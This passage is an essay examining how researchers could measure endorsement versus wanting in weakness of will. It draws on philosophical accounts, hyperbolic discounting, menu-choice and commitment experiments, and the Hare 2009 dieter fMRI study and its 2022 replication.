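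The simplest way to allow for Sam is to give up the principle that people always want more what they judge better. Alfred Mele does this, arguing that how strongly a person wants something can differ from how good they judge it to be, for instance because the reward is close at hand. The experiments on wanting and liking make this plausible for people, even though rats don't judge what is best. A cue made the rats work harder for sugar without any sign that they expected the sugar to be nicer.

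If wanting can overpower judgement, though, Sam's drinking may be compulsive rather than akratic. In *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, a Brains Blog roundtable of philosophers and psychologists, Neil Levy describes a case that suggests a test. Nessa believes she judges that she ought to work on a paper tonight, but she watches Netflix. She would have worked if someone had paid her to, or if there had been less to watch. This sensitivity to incentives is some evidence that she acted freely, and an experimenter could test for it by varying the incentives.

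### Broken resolutions

Richard Holton argues that weakness of will is different from akrasia. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), he imagines a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but keeps eating it. If the man has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps giving in, he is weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits his inconsistency and has never intended to stop, he is akratic but not weak-willed.

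Holton defines a resolution as an intention that someone forms partly to hold out against desires she expects to have later. She is weak-willed if she unreasonably revises it because of those desires. Sometimes revising it is reasonable, as when someone has resolved to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. She would be stubborn to persist once her thirst became enormous.

The dieter breaks her resolution whether or not her judgement changes. Alison McIntyre draws on this point and argues that people who give in while admitting that they shouldn't are usually more rational than people who talk themselves into thinking that they should. For an experimenter, a broken resolution shows that the position the dieter held on Sunday failed to control what she did on Friday, but not that she still held it on Friday.

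Her own description of what she did may not help either. Holton originally claimed that the ordinary use of "weakness of will" matched his definition. Mele tested this with a story about Joe, a smoker who judges it best to quit but never decides to. Eighty per cent of his respondents agreed that Joe displayed some weakness of will. But when Mele asked instead whether Joe displayed no weakness of will, only 58% disagreed, so the answers depended heavily on the wording.

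May and Holton (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, separated the two ideas more carefully by writing stories in which a character violates a judgement, a resolution, both or neither. For example, Newman thinks it best to diet and plans to, but eats a colleague's doughnuts two weeks later. Christabel, a married Victorian, thinks an affair would be wrong and probably disastrous, but plans to have one and does. Readers rated their agreement that the character displayed weakness of will from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Because the plots varied so much, a second experiment used a single plot, about a man deciding whether to go skydiving against medical advice.

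| Mean agreement | Both violated | Judgement only | Resolution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied stories (97 readers) | 5.57 | 4.29 | 4.19 | 3.08 |
| Skydiving stories (274 readers) | 4.01 | 3.00 | 3.54 | 2.00 |

In both experiments, each kind of violation raised the ratings, but neither alone brought the average far above neutral. May and Holton conclude that the ordinary concept of weakness of will is a loose cluster of features with no strict definition.

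They suspected that the skydiving ratings were lower because nobody in those stories did anything bad. In a further experiment, 117 students were more willing to call a man weak-willed for abandoning his reading to pick drunken fights than for abandoning it to watch a film. But the difference was only about half a point, while the ratings for characters who violated both a judgement and a resolution had fallen by a point and a half. Mele suggests that readers may have been reluctant to call a parachute jump weak, which could explain some of the rest.

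When the dieter says on Saturday that she was weak, she may mean that she acted against her judgement, that she broke a resolution, or, in part, that she disapproves of what she did. A questionnaire would do better to avoid the word "weak" and ask about each of these meanings separately.

### How a preference can reverse

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains broken resolutions by the way people discount delayed rewards, meaning that they value them less the longer the wait. He argues that the discounting follows a hyperbola:

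V = A/(1 + kD)

Here V is the present value of a reward, A is its value if received immediately, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. Value drops quickly at first, then more slowly as the delay grows. Monterosso and Ainslie (2006), in *The behavioral economics of will in recovery from addiction*, point out that this implies people temporarily prefer smaller rewards when they are imminent.

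Suppose that the cake is worth 5 to the dieter and that refusing it will earn her a good result, worth 10, at her weigh-in on the Monday after the party. Let k be 1 per day. At the party there is no delay for the cake and three days' delay for the weigh-in:

Cake: 5/(1 + 0) = 5. Weigh-in: 10/(1 + 3) = 2.5.

She eats the cake. On the previous Sunday, when she made her resolution, the party was five days away and the weigh-in eight:

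Cake: 5/(1 + 5) = 0.83. Weigh-in: 10/(1 + 8) = 1.11.

On Sunday she preferred to refuse. Her preference reverses when 5/(1 + t) equals 10/(4 + t), where t is the number of days until the party. This gives t = 2, which is Wednesday.

The standard economic model, exponential discounting, predicts no such reversal. Each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same fraction, δ. The cake is worth 5δᵗ and the weigh-in 10δᵗ⁺³, so the weigh-in is always worth 2δ³ times as much as the cake. Whichever she prefers, the passage of time alone can't change her preference.

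*Breakdown of Will*, Scott-Kakures's review of Ainslie's book of the same name, quotes a demonstration that Ainslie gives to audiences. More than half usually prefer a cheque for $100 now to one for $200 in three years. When he offers $100 in six years or $200 in nine, almost everyone takes the $200. The hyperbolic formula gives this result for anyone whose k is above one third per year. But the audience answers both questions on the same day, so the answers show that delay affects preferences as the formula predicts, not that anyone has changed her mind. To show a change of mind, Ainslie would have to ask the same people again after six years.

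This explanation doesn't require the dieter to be in conflict at any one time. The weigh-in has the higher value on Sunday and the cake does on Friday, so a single valuation process could produce the resolution and then the lapse. Scott-Kakures also objects that hyperbolic discounting gives inconsistency over time, while the akratic person is supposed to think another action better even as she reaches for the bottle. To illustrate Ainslie's theory, Scott-Kakures uses the novelist John Cheever, who woke at three in the morning full of guilt about his drinking and reached for the whiskey at noon. Cheever's journal is good evidence of what he thought at three in the morning but much weaker evidence of what he thought at noon.

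Ainslie can also explain how a resolution sometimes succeeds. He thinks people adopt personal rules, under which they treat today's choice as a precedent for later ones and so choose between whole series of rewards. Suppose the dieter faces the same choice every day and treats today's choice as settling fifteen days, starting today. The fifteen cakes have a present value of 5(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/15), or about 16.59, and the fifteen later rewards have a present value of 10(1/4 + 1/5 + … + 1/18), or about 16.62. Refusing is therefore worth slightly more, although today's cake is still worth twice as much to her as today's alternative. If she treats the choice as settling only fourteen days, the cakes are worth more.

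Ainslie can therefore explain why she might think "I ought to refuse" while eating. He suggests that this belief is really a personal rule, and that people find such rules easier to keep if they think of value as something they discover. When she eats anyway, the rule has not motivated her enough to refuse. There would still be something to measure at the moment of action, but it would be a failed attempt to influence her choice, not a verdict independent of her preferences.

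The success of discounting models doesn't show that akrasia never happens. Nora Heinzelmann, another contributor to The Brains Blog, points out that these models assume that choice, preference and value always agree. If a diner orders dessert while telling her friends that she would really prefer a good night's sleep, then under these models the order and the remark can't both be genuine. Heinzelmann also notes that simple discounting can't explain a child who waits for a second marshmallow and then gives up and eats the first, because waiting should become more attractive as the second marshmallow gets closer.

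Levy suggests another way the dieter could change her mind. An unexpected cue for a reward produces a burst of dopamine, which he interprets as a sign that the world is better than predicted. The brain has to reconcile this signal with its picture of the world, and can do so by revising the judgement that this reward is off limits. She may now think that refusing would be rude, or that she has had a hard day. Levy developed the idea for addiction and calls its extension to ordinary temptation speculative. On Robinson and Berridge's theory, by contrast, the sight of the cake could increase her wanting and leave her judgement untouched. She eats the cake on either account, so her eating it doesn't decide between them.

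### Several valuation systems

Haas (2018), in *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will*, tries to explain how someone can do one thing while judging another to be better. Her summary for The Brains Blog describes three partly independent decision-making systems. A hardwired system produces automatic approach and withdrawal, a habitual system stores the values of actions that have worked in the past, and a deliberative system represents the possible outcomes of each action.

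Each system partly evaluates the options and estimates how accurate its evaluation is likely to be. The system with the highest expected accuracy controls the action, even if another system values a different option more highly. Haas assumes that judgement comes from the deliberative system, so on this account akrasia occurs when another system takes control.

Davidson's own example fits this well. Lying in bed, he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges it better to stay there and sleep, but gets up and brushes them anyway. On Haas's account, brushing has such a good record that the habitual system takes control, even though the deliberative system correctly assigns a higher value to sleep that night. Steven Byrnes analyses the more common problem of staying in bed when one ought to get up.

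Her explanation of Austin's ice cream is less successful. She proposes that the ice cream is so appealing that the hardwired system cuts the alternatives out of his decision tree, the branching set of options and consequences he is considering. He still represents the bad consequences of eating it, but no longer considers doing anything else. This explains his calm. But if he is no longer considering refusal, he can't be judging at that moment that refusal is better, and that judgment made the case akratic.

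Even the habit explanation needs an extra condition. Zina Ward gives the example of someone who sets out for a friend's party and absent-mindedly drives to work. The habitual system is in control, but the driver isn't weak-willed. Haas could say that the driver is weak-willed only if she judges, while turning towards work, that she should be going to the party. But Haas's model doesn't guarantee such a judgement, because one system takes control before any of them has fully evaluated the options.

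Habits may not explain much human weakness. Agnes Moors, also writing for The Brains Blog, cites five experiments that failed to induce habits in people. She thinks smokers who act against their better judgement usually have two conflicting goals, such as staying healthy and relieving stress. Conflicting goals would better explain the smoker who plans a midnight drive to buy cigarettes.

Researchers usually test for habit by making an outcome less valuable and seeing whether the person still pursues it. Suppose the dieter always has a biscuit at four o'clock, and experimenters feed her biscuits until she is sick of them. If she still takes the four o'clock biscuit while judging that she shouldn't, this would support Haas. Moors warns that the result could mislead, because a stressed person may keep eating when full in order to calm down. The experimenters would therefore need to check whether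 she has another reason for eating the biscuit.

Haas's account could also be true even if endorsement has no neural signal of its own. The dieter's judgement and her impulse would then be two valuations of the same options, differing only in that the judgement comes from the deliberative system. So simultaneous conflict is good evidence against a single valuation process, but not against the view that endorsement is a kind of valuation.

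### Asking at the moment of action

To know whether the dieter changed her mind, a researcher needs her judgement as she reaches for the cake. Experience sampling, which prompts people to answer questions during daily life, can come close to capturing it. The question has to be about eating this slice now, because someone who makes an exception "just this once" may still sincerely say that people on diets shouldn't eat cake. Asking separately what her friends or her doctor would think best would also help, because otherwise she may report their view as her own, as Hare suggested. Levy adds that people can be wrong about their own judgements, so one answer shouldn't settle the matter.

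The question may remind a guest of her resolution. The researcher should therefore leave some guests unasked and compare how many in each group eat the cake. If far fewer of the guests who were asked eat it, the question has changed what it was meant to measure, and their answers are a poor guide to what the other guests were thinking.

A stronger test would vary the delay. The researcher could offer the dieter a choice between cake and a larger reward three days after it, with the cake available in five days, in three days, tomorrow or now. Each time, the dieter would choose and say which option she thought better, all things considered. If discounting changes her mind, her choice and her judgement should switch at about the same delay, which would be two days in the example above. If she is akratic, her choice should switch while her judgement stays the same.

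The researcher could then keep the delays fixed and bring the cake into the room. On Levy's account, both the participant's judgement and her choice should shift towards the cake. If the cake's presence increases only her wanting, her choice should shift but her judgement should not. Since people like to appear consistent, some participants should give their judgement before they choose and others just afterwards. A participant who has just taken the cake has a motive to say it was the better option, which could make akrasia look like a change of mind.

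## Eliciting endorsement through reports and commitments

A researcher can ask the dieter what she thinks of eating the cake, or offer to keep the cake out of the room if she pays a small fee. Asking is easier, but she can just as easily give an answer that makes her look good. The offer takes more work to set up, but it gives her a reason to be sincere. Psychologists have mostly asked questions and economists have mostly made offers, though neither group set out to measure endorsement.

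### Reports in the moment

In *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues followed 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, for a week. Each carried a handheld device that beeped seven times a day at unpredictable moments. At each beep they reported whether they had a desire, or had had one in the last half hour, and what it was for. They rated its strength from 0 to 7, where 7 meant "irresistible". They then said whether they had tried to resist it and had acted on it, and finally rated from 0 to 4 how much it conflicted with their personal goals. They answered 92% of the beeps and reported 7,827 desires.

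The desires had an average strength of 4.08. About 47% of them conflicted with a goal at least mildly, and about a fifth were "quite" or "highly" conflicting. People tried to resist 42% of their desires. They acted on 70% of the desires they didn't resist and 17% of those they did resist.

People's ratings of how strong a desire was had almost no correlation (0.0003) with their ratings of how much it conflicted with their goals. If people judged a desire troublesome simply because they felt it strongly, the two ratings should have risen together. Another study gives some support for treating the strength rating as a measure of wanting. *Foods, Sex, and Drugs*, a review of research on appetites, reports that people whose nucleus accumbens responded more to food cues in a scanner also reported stronger food desires in daily life.

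The conflict rating measures endorsement less well. Conflict averaged 1.58 at work and 1.12 at home, and desires for sleep and leisure were among the most conflicted. Someone who longs for a nap during a meeting has a good reason not to take one, but she probably doesn't object to wanting sleep. The 47% therefore includes many desires that people would endorse. The rating could also miss a desire that someone is ashamed of but that doesn't interfere with her goals.

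Acting on a desire after trying to resist it is not necessarily akrasia. The person may have changed her mind, and Hofmann and colleagues counted someone as having acted even if she ate only part of a chocolate bar. Better evidence comes from situations where other people were already doing what the participant wanted to do. Participants then resisted 28% of their desires instead of 38%, and acted on them more often, but they reported just as much conflict. This suggests that they gave in without losing their objection. It doesn't show that they still judged resisting to be better, since a person can see a reason against eating cake and think that other reasons outweigh it.

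The most obvious confound is that people give socially approved answers. Hofmann and colleagues had 69 other people rate how problematic each kind of desire would be for the average person. Women reported more conflict than men, although the raters considered women's desires less problematic. People with a strong sense of entitlement reported less conflict, although the raters considered their desires, if anything, slightly more problematic. So the conflict ratings depended partly on who was answering. Some people may have shaded their answers or simply held themselves to different standards. The raters' judgments can't distinguish between these explanations, because an entitled person may sincerely see nothing wrong with a desire that others would disown. Steven Byrnes's model of the brain gives a further reason to expect the values people profess to be flattering.

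People who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported less conflict, and the raters agreed that their desires were less problematic. This agreement means that a low conflict rating need not come from denial. The high scorers were no better than others at resisting a desire once they tried. Wenzel (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, cites this as evidence against the common view that self-controlled people are unusually good at resisting desires.

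### Three questions for a smoker

An addiction researcher can ask a smoker separately how much she craves a cigarette, how much she enjoyed the last one and how much she wishes to quit. The ten-year study of drinkers mentioned earlier collected ratings of wanting and liking. A rating of the wish to quit is meant to capture endorsement, but "I wish to quit" could express a second-order desire, a judgement or a resolution. These can differ, as they do for the smoker who is nursing her father.

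A smoker also knows which answer her doctor wants to hear, and a patient at a clinic has more reason than most to give it. The craving rating has the opposite weakness, since it misses any want she hasn't noticed. The researcher should ask about quitting both during a craving and an hour or two later, in case the craving sways her answer. If she wishes to quit both times, it would still help to know whether she would sacrifice anything to do so.

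### Choosing a smaller menu

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, worked out what a choice like this could reveal. They considered preferences among menus, meaning sets of options from which a person will choose later. Suppose that the dieter decides in the morning, before she is hungry, where to have lunch. One café serves only salad, another serves only cake, and a third serves both. If she prefers salad and cake doesn't tempt her, the third café is as good as the first, because she can order salad at either. If she strictly prefers the café without cake, she must expect the presence of cake to make her worse off. With ≻ for "is strictly preferred to", this is:

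{salad} ≻ {salad, cake}

She might expect to give in and eat the cake, in which case the third café is no better to her than the one that serves only cake. Or she might expect to order the salad after a struggle. The third café then falls between the other two:

{salad} ≻ {salad, cake} ≻ {cake}

Gul and Pesendorfer's key axiom, Set Betweenness, allows for both possibilities. Let ≽ mean "is at least as good as", and let A ∪ B be the menu that contains everything on A and everything on B. For any two menus:

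If A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B

In other words, a combined menu is never better than the better of the two or worse than the worse. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that someone who satisfies this axiom and three standard ones chooses as if she valued each menu by this formula:

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Here x and y range over the options on the menu, u is what an option is worth to her when it is the only one available, and v is how tempting it is. She picks the option with the highest sum of u and v. Self-control lowers her utility by the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one she picks.

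Suppose salad has u = 10 and v = 1, while cake has u = 4 and v = 5. The salad café is worth 10 + 1 − 1 = 10 to her, and the cake café is worth 4 + 5 − 5 = 4. At the third café, salad scores 11 and cake scores 9, so she orders salad, but the menu is worth only 11 − 5 = 6, which is 4 less than the salad café because she has to resist the cake. If cake were more tempting, with v = 9, it would score 13 and she would order it. The menu would then be worth 13 − 9 = 4, the same as the cake café.

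This model is attractive because u resembles endorsement, v resembles wanting, and a researcher can infer both from choices. The two can also conflict at a single moment, as when the dieter orders salad while the cake tempts her. If she instead expected her preference to reverse by lunchtime, she would want the cake removed only because she expected to eat it. So if she paid to remove a cake she expected to refuse, that would be evidence of temptation rather than an expected reversal.

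But u measures only what she prefers in the absence of temptation, and she can prefer one option without rejecting her desire for the alternative. Frankfurt's doctor, for example, wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug but would still pay to have the drug locked up.

Set Betweenness also excludes some plausible preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might add up, making a larger menu worse than either of its parts. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that the axiom rules out plausible and interesting forms of temptation. Guilt is an especially relevant case because it is closer than temptation to what a researcher studying endorsement is looking for. The dieter might eat cake with a clear conscience where there is nothing else, but feel guilty eating it where she could have had salad. If she expected to eat cake at the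 third café, she would rank that café last, which the axiom forbids.

### Paying to avoid a struggle

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for people who commit themselves even though they expect to resist temptation. She recruited 120 participants at New York University and had each write down an incredible or strange event from their own life. An assistant picked the most entertaining story. For 45 minutes, the participants then watched a number that changed every second and typed in the latest one at five random prompts, earning $2 per correct answer. Anyone who read the winning story during the task could earn money on only four of the five prompts.

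Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a choice during the task. Ranking a menu higher made them more likely to get it, but half the time Toussaert gave them the choice regardless of their ranking. She could therefore observe people who faced the temptation after asking not to.

Forty-three participants (36%) ranked having no access first and having the choice second, the ranking of someone who would rather not be tempted but expects to resist. Only three (2.5%) gave the ranking of someone who expects to give in. There were 13 possible rankings, so random answers would have put about 7.7% of people in each. Another 41 participants preferred to keep the choice open.

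Ranking the menus required no sacrifice, so Toussaert also asked how much money people would give up, or how many extra minutes they would work, to get a menu they had ranked higher. When she counted only preferences that people would give up money or work longer for, the share who wanted protection from a temptation they expected to resist fell from 36% to 23%. Price had a much larger effect in an earlier experiment she cites, in which 59% of participants chose commitment when it was free and almost none did when it cost 25 cents.

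All but one of the 43 guessed that a person with the same ranking would leave the story alone. Their own behavior fit this guess. Of the 27 who ended up with the choice, only one read the story, compared with a quarter of the other participants who had the choice. Among the 43, those who were interested in the story offered an average of 20 cents to remove the choice, and those who were not offered 7 cents. People who doubted that they would resist did not offer more.

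These participants seem to have paid to avoid the effort of resisting, which is a problem for the view that commitment is an admission of weakness. Their scores give this interpretation some support. About 52% of the participants without access answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those who had the choice, though the difference was only marginally significant once Toussaert accounted for their preferences among the menus.

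The results are better evidence for conflict at a single moment than for disowned desires. A participant could be proud of her curiosity and still prefer that it not distract her for 45 minutes. The setting also made accurate predictions easy, because everything took place within two hours and the story was the only distraction.

### Who takes up commitment

Outside the laboratory, fewer people seem to want commitment than these theories might suggest. *Temptation and Self Control*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, notes that behavioural economists created most formal commitment devices and that these operate on a relatively small scale. People who don't realise that they will give in to temptation have no reason to pay for such a device, so low demand can't show that they endorse giving in.

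High demand is hard to interpret too. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they visited it a certain number of times in the next four weeks. Someone who trusted herself to go as often as she wished would gain nothing by accepting the condition. Yet 64% accepted it when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12, and 32% when it was 16.

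The researchers then offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only if the member went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the target, although few gym members can be struggling against an urge to exercise. About half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Carrera and colleagues checked that people weren't confusing the two contracts or ignoring the questions. They suggest that people often misjudge what such an offer is worth, so that some accept by mistake, and that perceived social pressure may contribute. A wish to please the researcher by accepting any offer could explain why people took both kinds of contract, whereas a wish to seem keen on exercise could explain only the contracts to go more.

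The contracts also did not identify the people who best understood their own weakness. Members tended to overestimate how often they would go. When the researchers told some of them this and showed them their past attendance, fewer took the contracts to go more. Turning down a contract can therefore be a sign of self-knowledge, since a member who now expects to go nine times would expect to forfeit $80 under a 12-visit contract.

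John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that commitment helps people who are fully aware of their self-control problems but may harm those who are only partly aware. In John's field experiment, low-income savers chose their own savings plan and their own penalty for abandoning it. About 55% defaulted and lost money. They knew they needed a commitment, but may have defaulted because they underestimated the penalty needed to keep them saving.

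Carrera and colleagues also developed a measure that seems to track self-knowledge more closely. They asked members how often they would go to the gym if they earned various amounts per visit, and how much they valued those payments in advance. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra cent per visit at about eight cents. If she values it at more, she must also want the extra visits it would lead to. On average, members valued this change in their behaviour at $1.78 to $3.00 per visit. This figure rose when members learned about their overconfidence, and it was unrelated to whether they took the contracts. The measure can miss people who will later fall short, because a member who wrongly expects to go as often as she wants sees nothing to correct.

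### A combined procedure

A researcher could combine a private report with a choice of menus. In the morning, before lunch, the dieter would rate how much she wants cake, then say whether she thinks it would be better to eat it, all things considered, and whether she would prefer not to have the desire. She would then rank the three cafés, say what she would pay to get a higher-ranked one, and predict what she would order where both dishes were available. Half the participants should rank the cafés first, since someone who has just said it would be better not to eat cake may pay to avoid it to look consistent. The researcher would send some participants to the third café whatever they had chosen, and would also let everyone pay to have the salad removed. Anyone who paid to remove the cake on one occasion and the salad on another would probably be answering carelessly or misjudging the offers.

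Suppose the dieter disowns her desire for cake but won't pay to avoid it. If she predicts that she will order salad and does so, her report may be sincere, because she may not need to pay for help if she finds cake easy to resist. If she predicts salad and orders cake, she was probably unaware of her weakness, although she may have changed her mind at the counter. If she predicts that she will order cake and still won't pay a cent to prevent it, we have more reason to suspect that she gave the answer she thought she should.

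She might instead say she is happy to have the desire but still pay to keep cake off the menu. The most likely explanation is that she wants to avoid the effort of resisting, so the researcher should record a temptation rather than a disowned desire. He could also show her the two answers and ask which she stands by, but she might be deciding for the first time.

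## The dieters' experiment and its replication

The dieter's reports and menu choices can show what she thinks about eating cake and what she would pay to avoid it, but not what happens in her brain as she decides. In *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009) scanned the brains of self-described dieters as they chose what to eat. The paper had more than 2,000 citations when Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022) published the first direct replication, *Can we have a second helping?*

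Neither team set out to measure endorsement, but their experiments are relevant to it because some participants mostly chose junk food. If those participants still endorsed their diets while choosing, a brain signal that tracked endorsement should have differed from one that tracked only their choices.

### Rating and choosing

Each participant in the 2009 experiment did three tasks in the scanner. She rated pictures of 50 foods, from Snickers bars to cauliflower, for how good they tasted, then for how healthy they were. The researchers picked a reference item, such as crackers, that she had rated neutral for both taste and health. She then saw each food again and chose between eating it and eating the reference item, answering strong no, no, neutral, yes or strong yes. Afterward, the researchers picked one of these choices at random and she had to eat what she had chosen, which gave her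 a reason to take every choice seriously.

Hare and colleagues call the strength of her answer the food's goal value. It measures how much the food is worth to her at the moment of choice, compared with the reference item. Because it comes from her choice, it reflects everything that influenced that choice, including influences she doesn't approve of.

Many researchers think that people arrive at a goal value by adding up an option's attributes after multiplying each one by a weight. Berkman, Hutcherson and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Control as Value-Based Choice*, apply this idea to self-control. With taste and health as the only attributes, the formula is:

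Goal value = (taste weight × taste rating) + (health weight × health rating)

Suppose ratings run from −2 to +2, so that the reference item scores 0 on both scales and has a goal value of 0. Two people rate ice cream +2 for taste and −2 for health. The first has a taste weight of 0.8 and a health weight of 0.2:

(0.8 × 2) + (0.2 × −2) = 1.2

She eats the ice cream. The second has weights of 0.3 and 0.7:

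(0.3 × 2) + (0.7 × −2) = −0.8

The second woman takes the crackers. Both women agree that ice cream is delicious and very unhealthy, and they differ only in how much weight they give each fact. The formula doesn't require her to struggle against an urge. Berkman and colleagues suggest that the feeling of an impulsive side fighting a deliberative side may be misleading.

Under the formula, anyone who turns down the ice cream should accept cauliflower that she rates −2 for taste and +2 for health, because reversing both ratings reverses the sign of the result. For the second woman, this cauliflower is worth 0.8. Yet Hare said in a Caltech press release, published by Medical Xpress as *Researchers pinpoint the mechanisms of self-control in the brain* (2009), that participants would give up ice cream for the reference item but would rarely agree to eat cauliflower if they disliked it. Perhaps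 a bad enough taste rules a food out, however healthy it is. So the weights, which summarize someone's choices over many foods, may not describe how she makes each one.

### Sorting the participants

Hare and colleagues divided participants into 19 self-controllers and 18 non-self-controllers on the basis of their choices. Scholz and colleagues, who corresponded with the original team, list three criteria for a self-controller:

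- She exercised self-control on more than half of the trials that called for it, by refusing foods she liked but considered unhealthy or choosing foods she disliked but considered healthy.
- Her health ratings had a larger effect on her choices than her taste ratings did, in a statistical model that included both.
- Her health ratings alone predicted her choices better than her taste ratings alone.

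Non-self-controllers met none of the criteria. The researchers scanned 52 people and excluded 15 because of their choices, according to the paper's supplement as quoted in The Neurocritic's blog post *The Constant State of Desire* (2009). The experiment therefore compared two extremes and left out the people in between.

Self-controllers turned down most of the foods they liked but considered unhealthy, while non-self-controllers chose by taste alone. *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC*, a later paper from the same research programme, describes this as a difference in how much weight the groups gave to health relative to taste.

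### Four predictions

Hare and colleagues made two predictions about the vmPFC, the value region. The first was that its activity would follow goal value in everyone, and it did. The more strongly a participant said yes, the more active the vmPFC was, whichever group she was in. This supports the idea that a single value signal guides choice with or without self-control.

They also predicted that vmPFC activity would reflect health ratings only in self-controllers. It varied with both health and taste ratings in that group, but only with taste ratings in non-self-controllers. Across all 37 participants, the more health ratings influenced someone's choices, the more they influenced her vmPFC activity (regression coefficient 0.847).

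This result follows largely from the first one, because of the way the researchers formed the groups. Suppose that activity in some part of the vmPFC is proportional to goal value, with c as the constant of proportion. Putting the weighted sum in place of goal value gives:

Activity = (c × taste weight × taste rating) + (c × health weight × health rating)

If a participant's health weight is close to zero, her health ratings will barely affect this activity, whatever she thinks of her diet. Hare and colleagues put people in the non-self-controller group because health had little influence on their choices. They then tested whether health influenced activity at the points in the vmPFC that best tracked those same choices. The Neurocritic hinted that the 0.847 was suspiciously high, and this overlap may explain part of it.

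The second result, an effect of health in the self-controllers' scans, counts against the possibility that the vmPFC followed only taste. The first result left that possibility open, because taste contributes to their goal values, so activity that followed only taste would still have roughly matched those values. A later paper, *BOLD activity during emotion reappraisal positively correlates with dietary self-control success*, also reports that overlapping regions followed the value, taste and healthiness of foods.

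Hare and colleagues' third prediction was that the dlPFC, the region linked with control, would be more active when people exercised self-control than when they failed to. Part of the left dlPFC showed this pattern in both groups. On successful trials, it was also more active in self-controllers than in non-self-controllers.

Finally, they predicted that the dlPFC and vmPFC would be functionally connected, with activity in one varying with activity in the other during the task. Among self-controllers, people with more dlPFC activity during self-control had a weaker vmPFC response to foods that they liked but considered unhealthy. The researchers found no direct connection between the two regions during the task, but they found that a third region, in the left inferior frontal gyrus, was connected to both. Activity in this third region fell as dlPFC activity rose during decisions about unhealthy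 foods, and vmPFC activity rose and fell with activity in the third region.

Hare and colleagues suggest that the dlPFC influences the vmPFC through this intermediary, but the data are correlations and can't show which region influences which. Scholz and colleagues also point out that a table in the original supplement lists a cluster near the midline whose activity rose with the dlPFC's. This cluster overlaps with the area that followed goal value in Scholz and colleagues' data, so a direct connection may exist but run in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

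### A second value signal?

In Haas's theory, described two sections earlier, several partly independent systems value the same options. Neuroscientists were debating a related question in 2009. Samuel McClure and his colleagues had proposed that a short-sighted valuation network, which includes the vmPFC, competes with a far-sighted one that includes the dlPFC. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher argued for a single valuation system.

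Hare and colleagues agreed with Kable and Glimcher on this point. They reasoned that if the dlPFC encoded its own far-sighted value for each food, its activity should correlate with health ratings. It didn't, so they concluded that the dlPFC adjusts the value signal in the vmPFC instead of computing a rival one.

A missing correlation in 37 people is weak evidence for this conclusion, and a later study complicates it. Cosme, Ludwig and Berkman (2019), in *Comparing two neurocognitive models of self-control during dietary decisions*, gave overweight and obese adults $2 each to bid for snacks. In 90 people, healthy snacks produced more dlPFC activity than unhealthy ones. The researchers, not the participants, had decided which snacks were healthy, so this isn't a direct test of the 2009 result. But it suggests that the dlPFC may respond to something about healthy food that the earlier study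 did not detect. Cosme and colleagues say it is unclear whether the dlPFC computes value, changes the weight given to health or does something else.

If the 2009 result is right, it is evidence against a separate store of health values in the dlPFC. It is much weaker evidence against a separate endorsement signal, because someone can consider a food healthy without endorsing a desire to eat it.

### Repeating the experiment

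Scholz and colleagues preregistered their replication by publishing a plan for it in advance. They scanned 80 people in the Netherlands and followed the original procedure closely. Because the Dutch don't usually eat some of the original American foods, the researchers assembled a new set and checked that people found it about as tasty and healthy, on average, as the old one.

Only 6 of the 80 participants met all three criteria for self-control, while 66 met none. This is less surprising given that people tend to weigh taste more heavily than health, according to *The unique neural circuits underlying top-down and bottom-up motivated self-control* (Bachman, Janet and colleagues, 2026). In case there were too few self-controllers, Scholz and colleagues had preregistered a more relaxed rule that counted anyone who exercised self-control on at least half of the relevant trials. This gave them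 15 self-controllers and 65 non-self-controllers.

The two groups behaved much like the original ones. Self-controllers said yes to 19% of the foods they liked but considered unhealthy, compared with 73% for non-self-controllers. The groups had almost identical opinions about which foods were healthy (their average health ratings of each food had a correlation of 0.989), so different beliefs about health don't explain the difference in their choices.

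Scholz and colleagues replicated the main 2009 finding that vmPFC activity tracked goal value in both groups. Using the original study's lenient statistical threshold, they also found activity that tracked goal value in the striatum, which suggests that the vmPFC is not the only brain region that represents an option's worth.

The results on health were weaker. Health ratings had a statistically significant effect on vmPFC activity in self-controllers and no significant effect in non-self-controllers, but this doesn't establish that the groups differed, because two effects of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Establishing a difference requires comparing the groups directly, and the 2009 paper did not report such a test. In the replication, the self-controllers' average effect was 0.369, which was 0.276 higher than the non-self-controllers'. The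 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.048 to 0.599, so the data are compatible with a substantial difference or with none.

The replication also found that vmPFC activity reflected taste only in the non-self-controllers, whereas in 2009 it did so in both groups. In both studies, people whose health ratings had more influence on their choices also showed more influence of health in the vmPFC, though the coefficient was smaller in the replication (0.639).

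The dlPFC finding did not replicate in the main comparison. Scholz and colleagues found no region that was significantly more active in self-controllers during successful self-control. At the lenient threshold, self-controllers had less activity in the dlPFC and vmPFC, but these differences were not significant after correcting for the number of places tested. Scholz and colleagues also think the region reported in 2009 is probably in the inferior frontal gyrus, outside what most anatomists would call the dlPFC.

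The evidence on connectivity was mixed. In the 15 self-controllers, the researchers did not find the original indirect route between the dlPFC and the vmPFC. When they included all 59 participants who had exercised any self-control, they found a version of that route, along with a small direct negative connection that the original team had predicted but not observed. They also found an unexpected positive connection in a nearby area.

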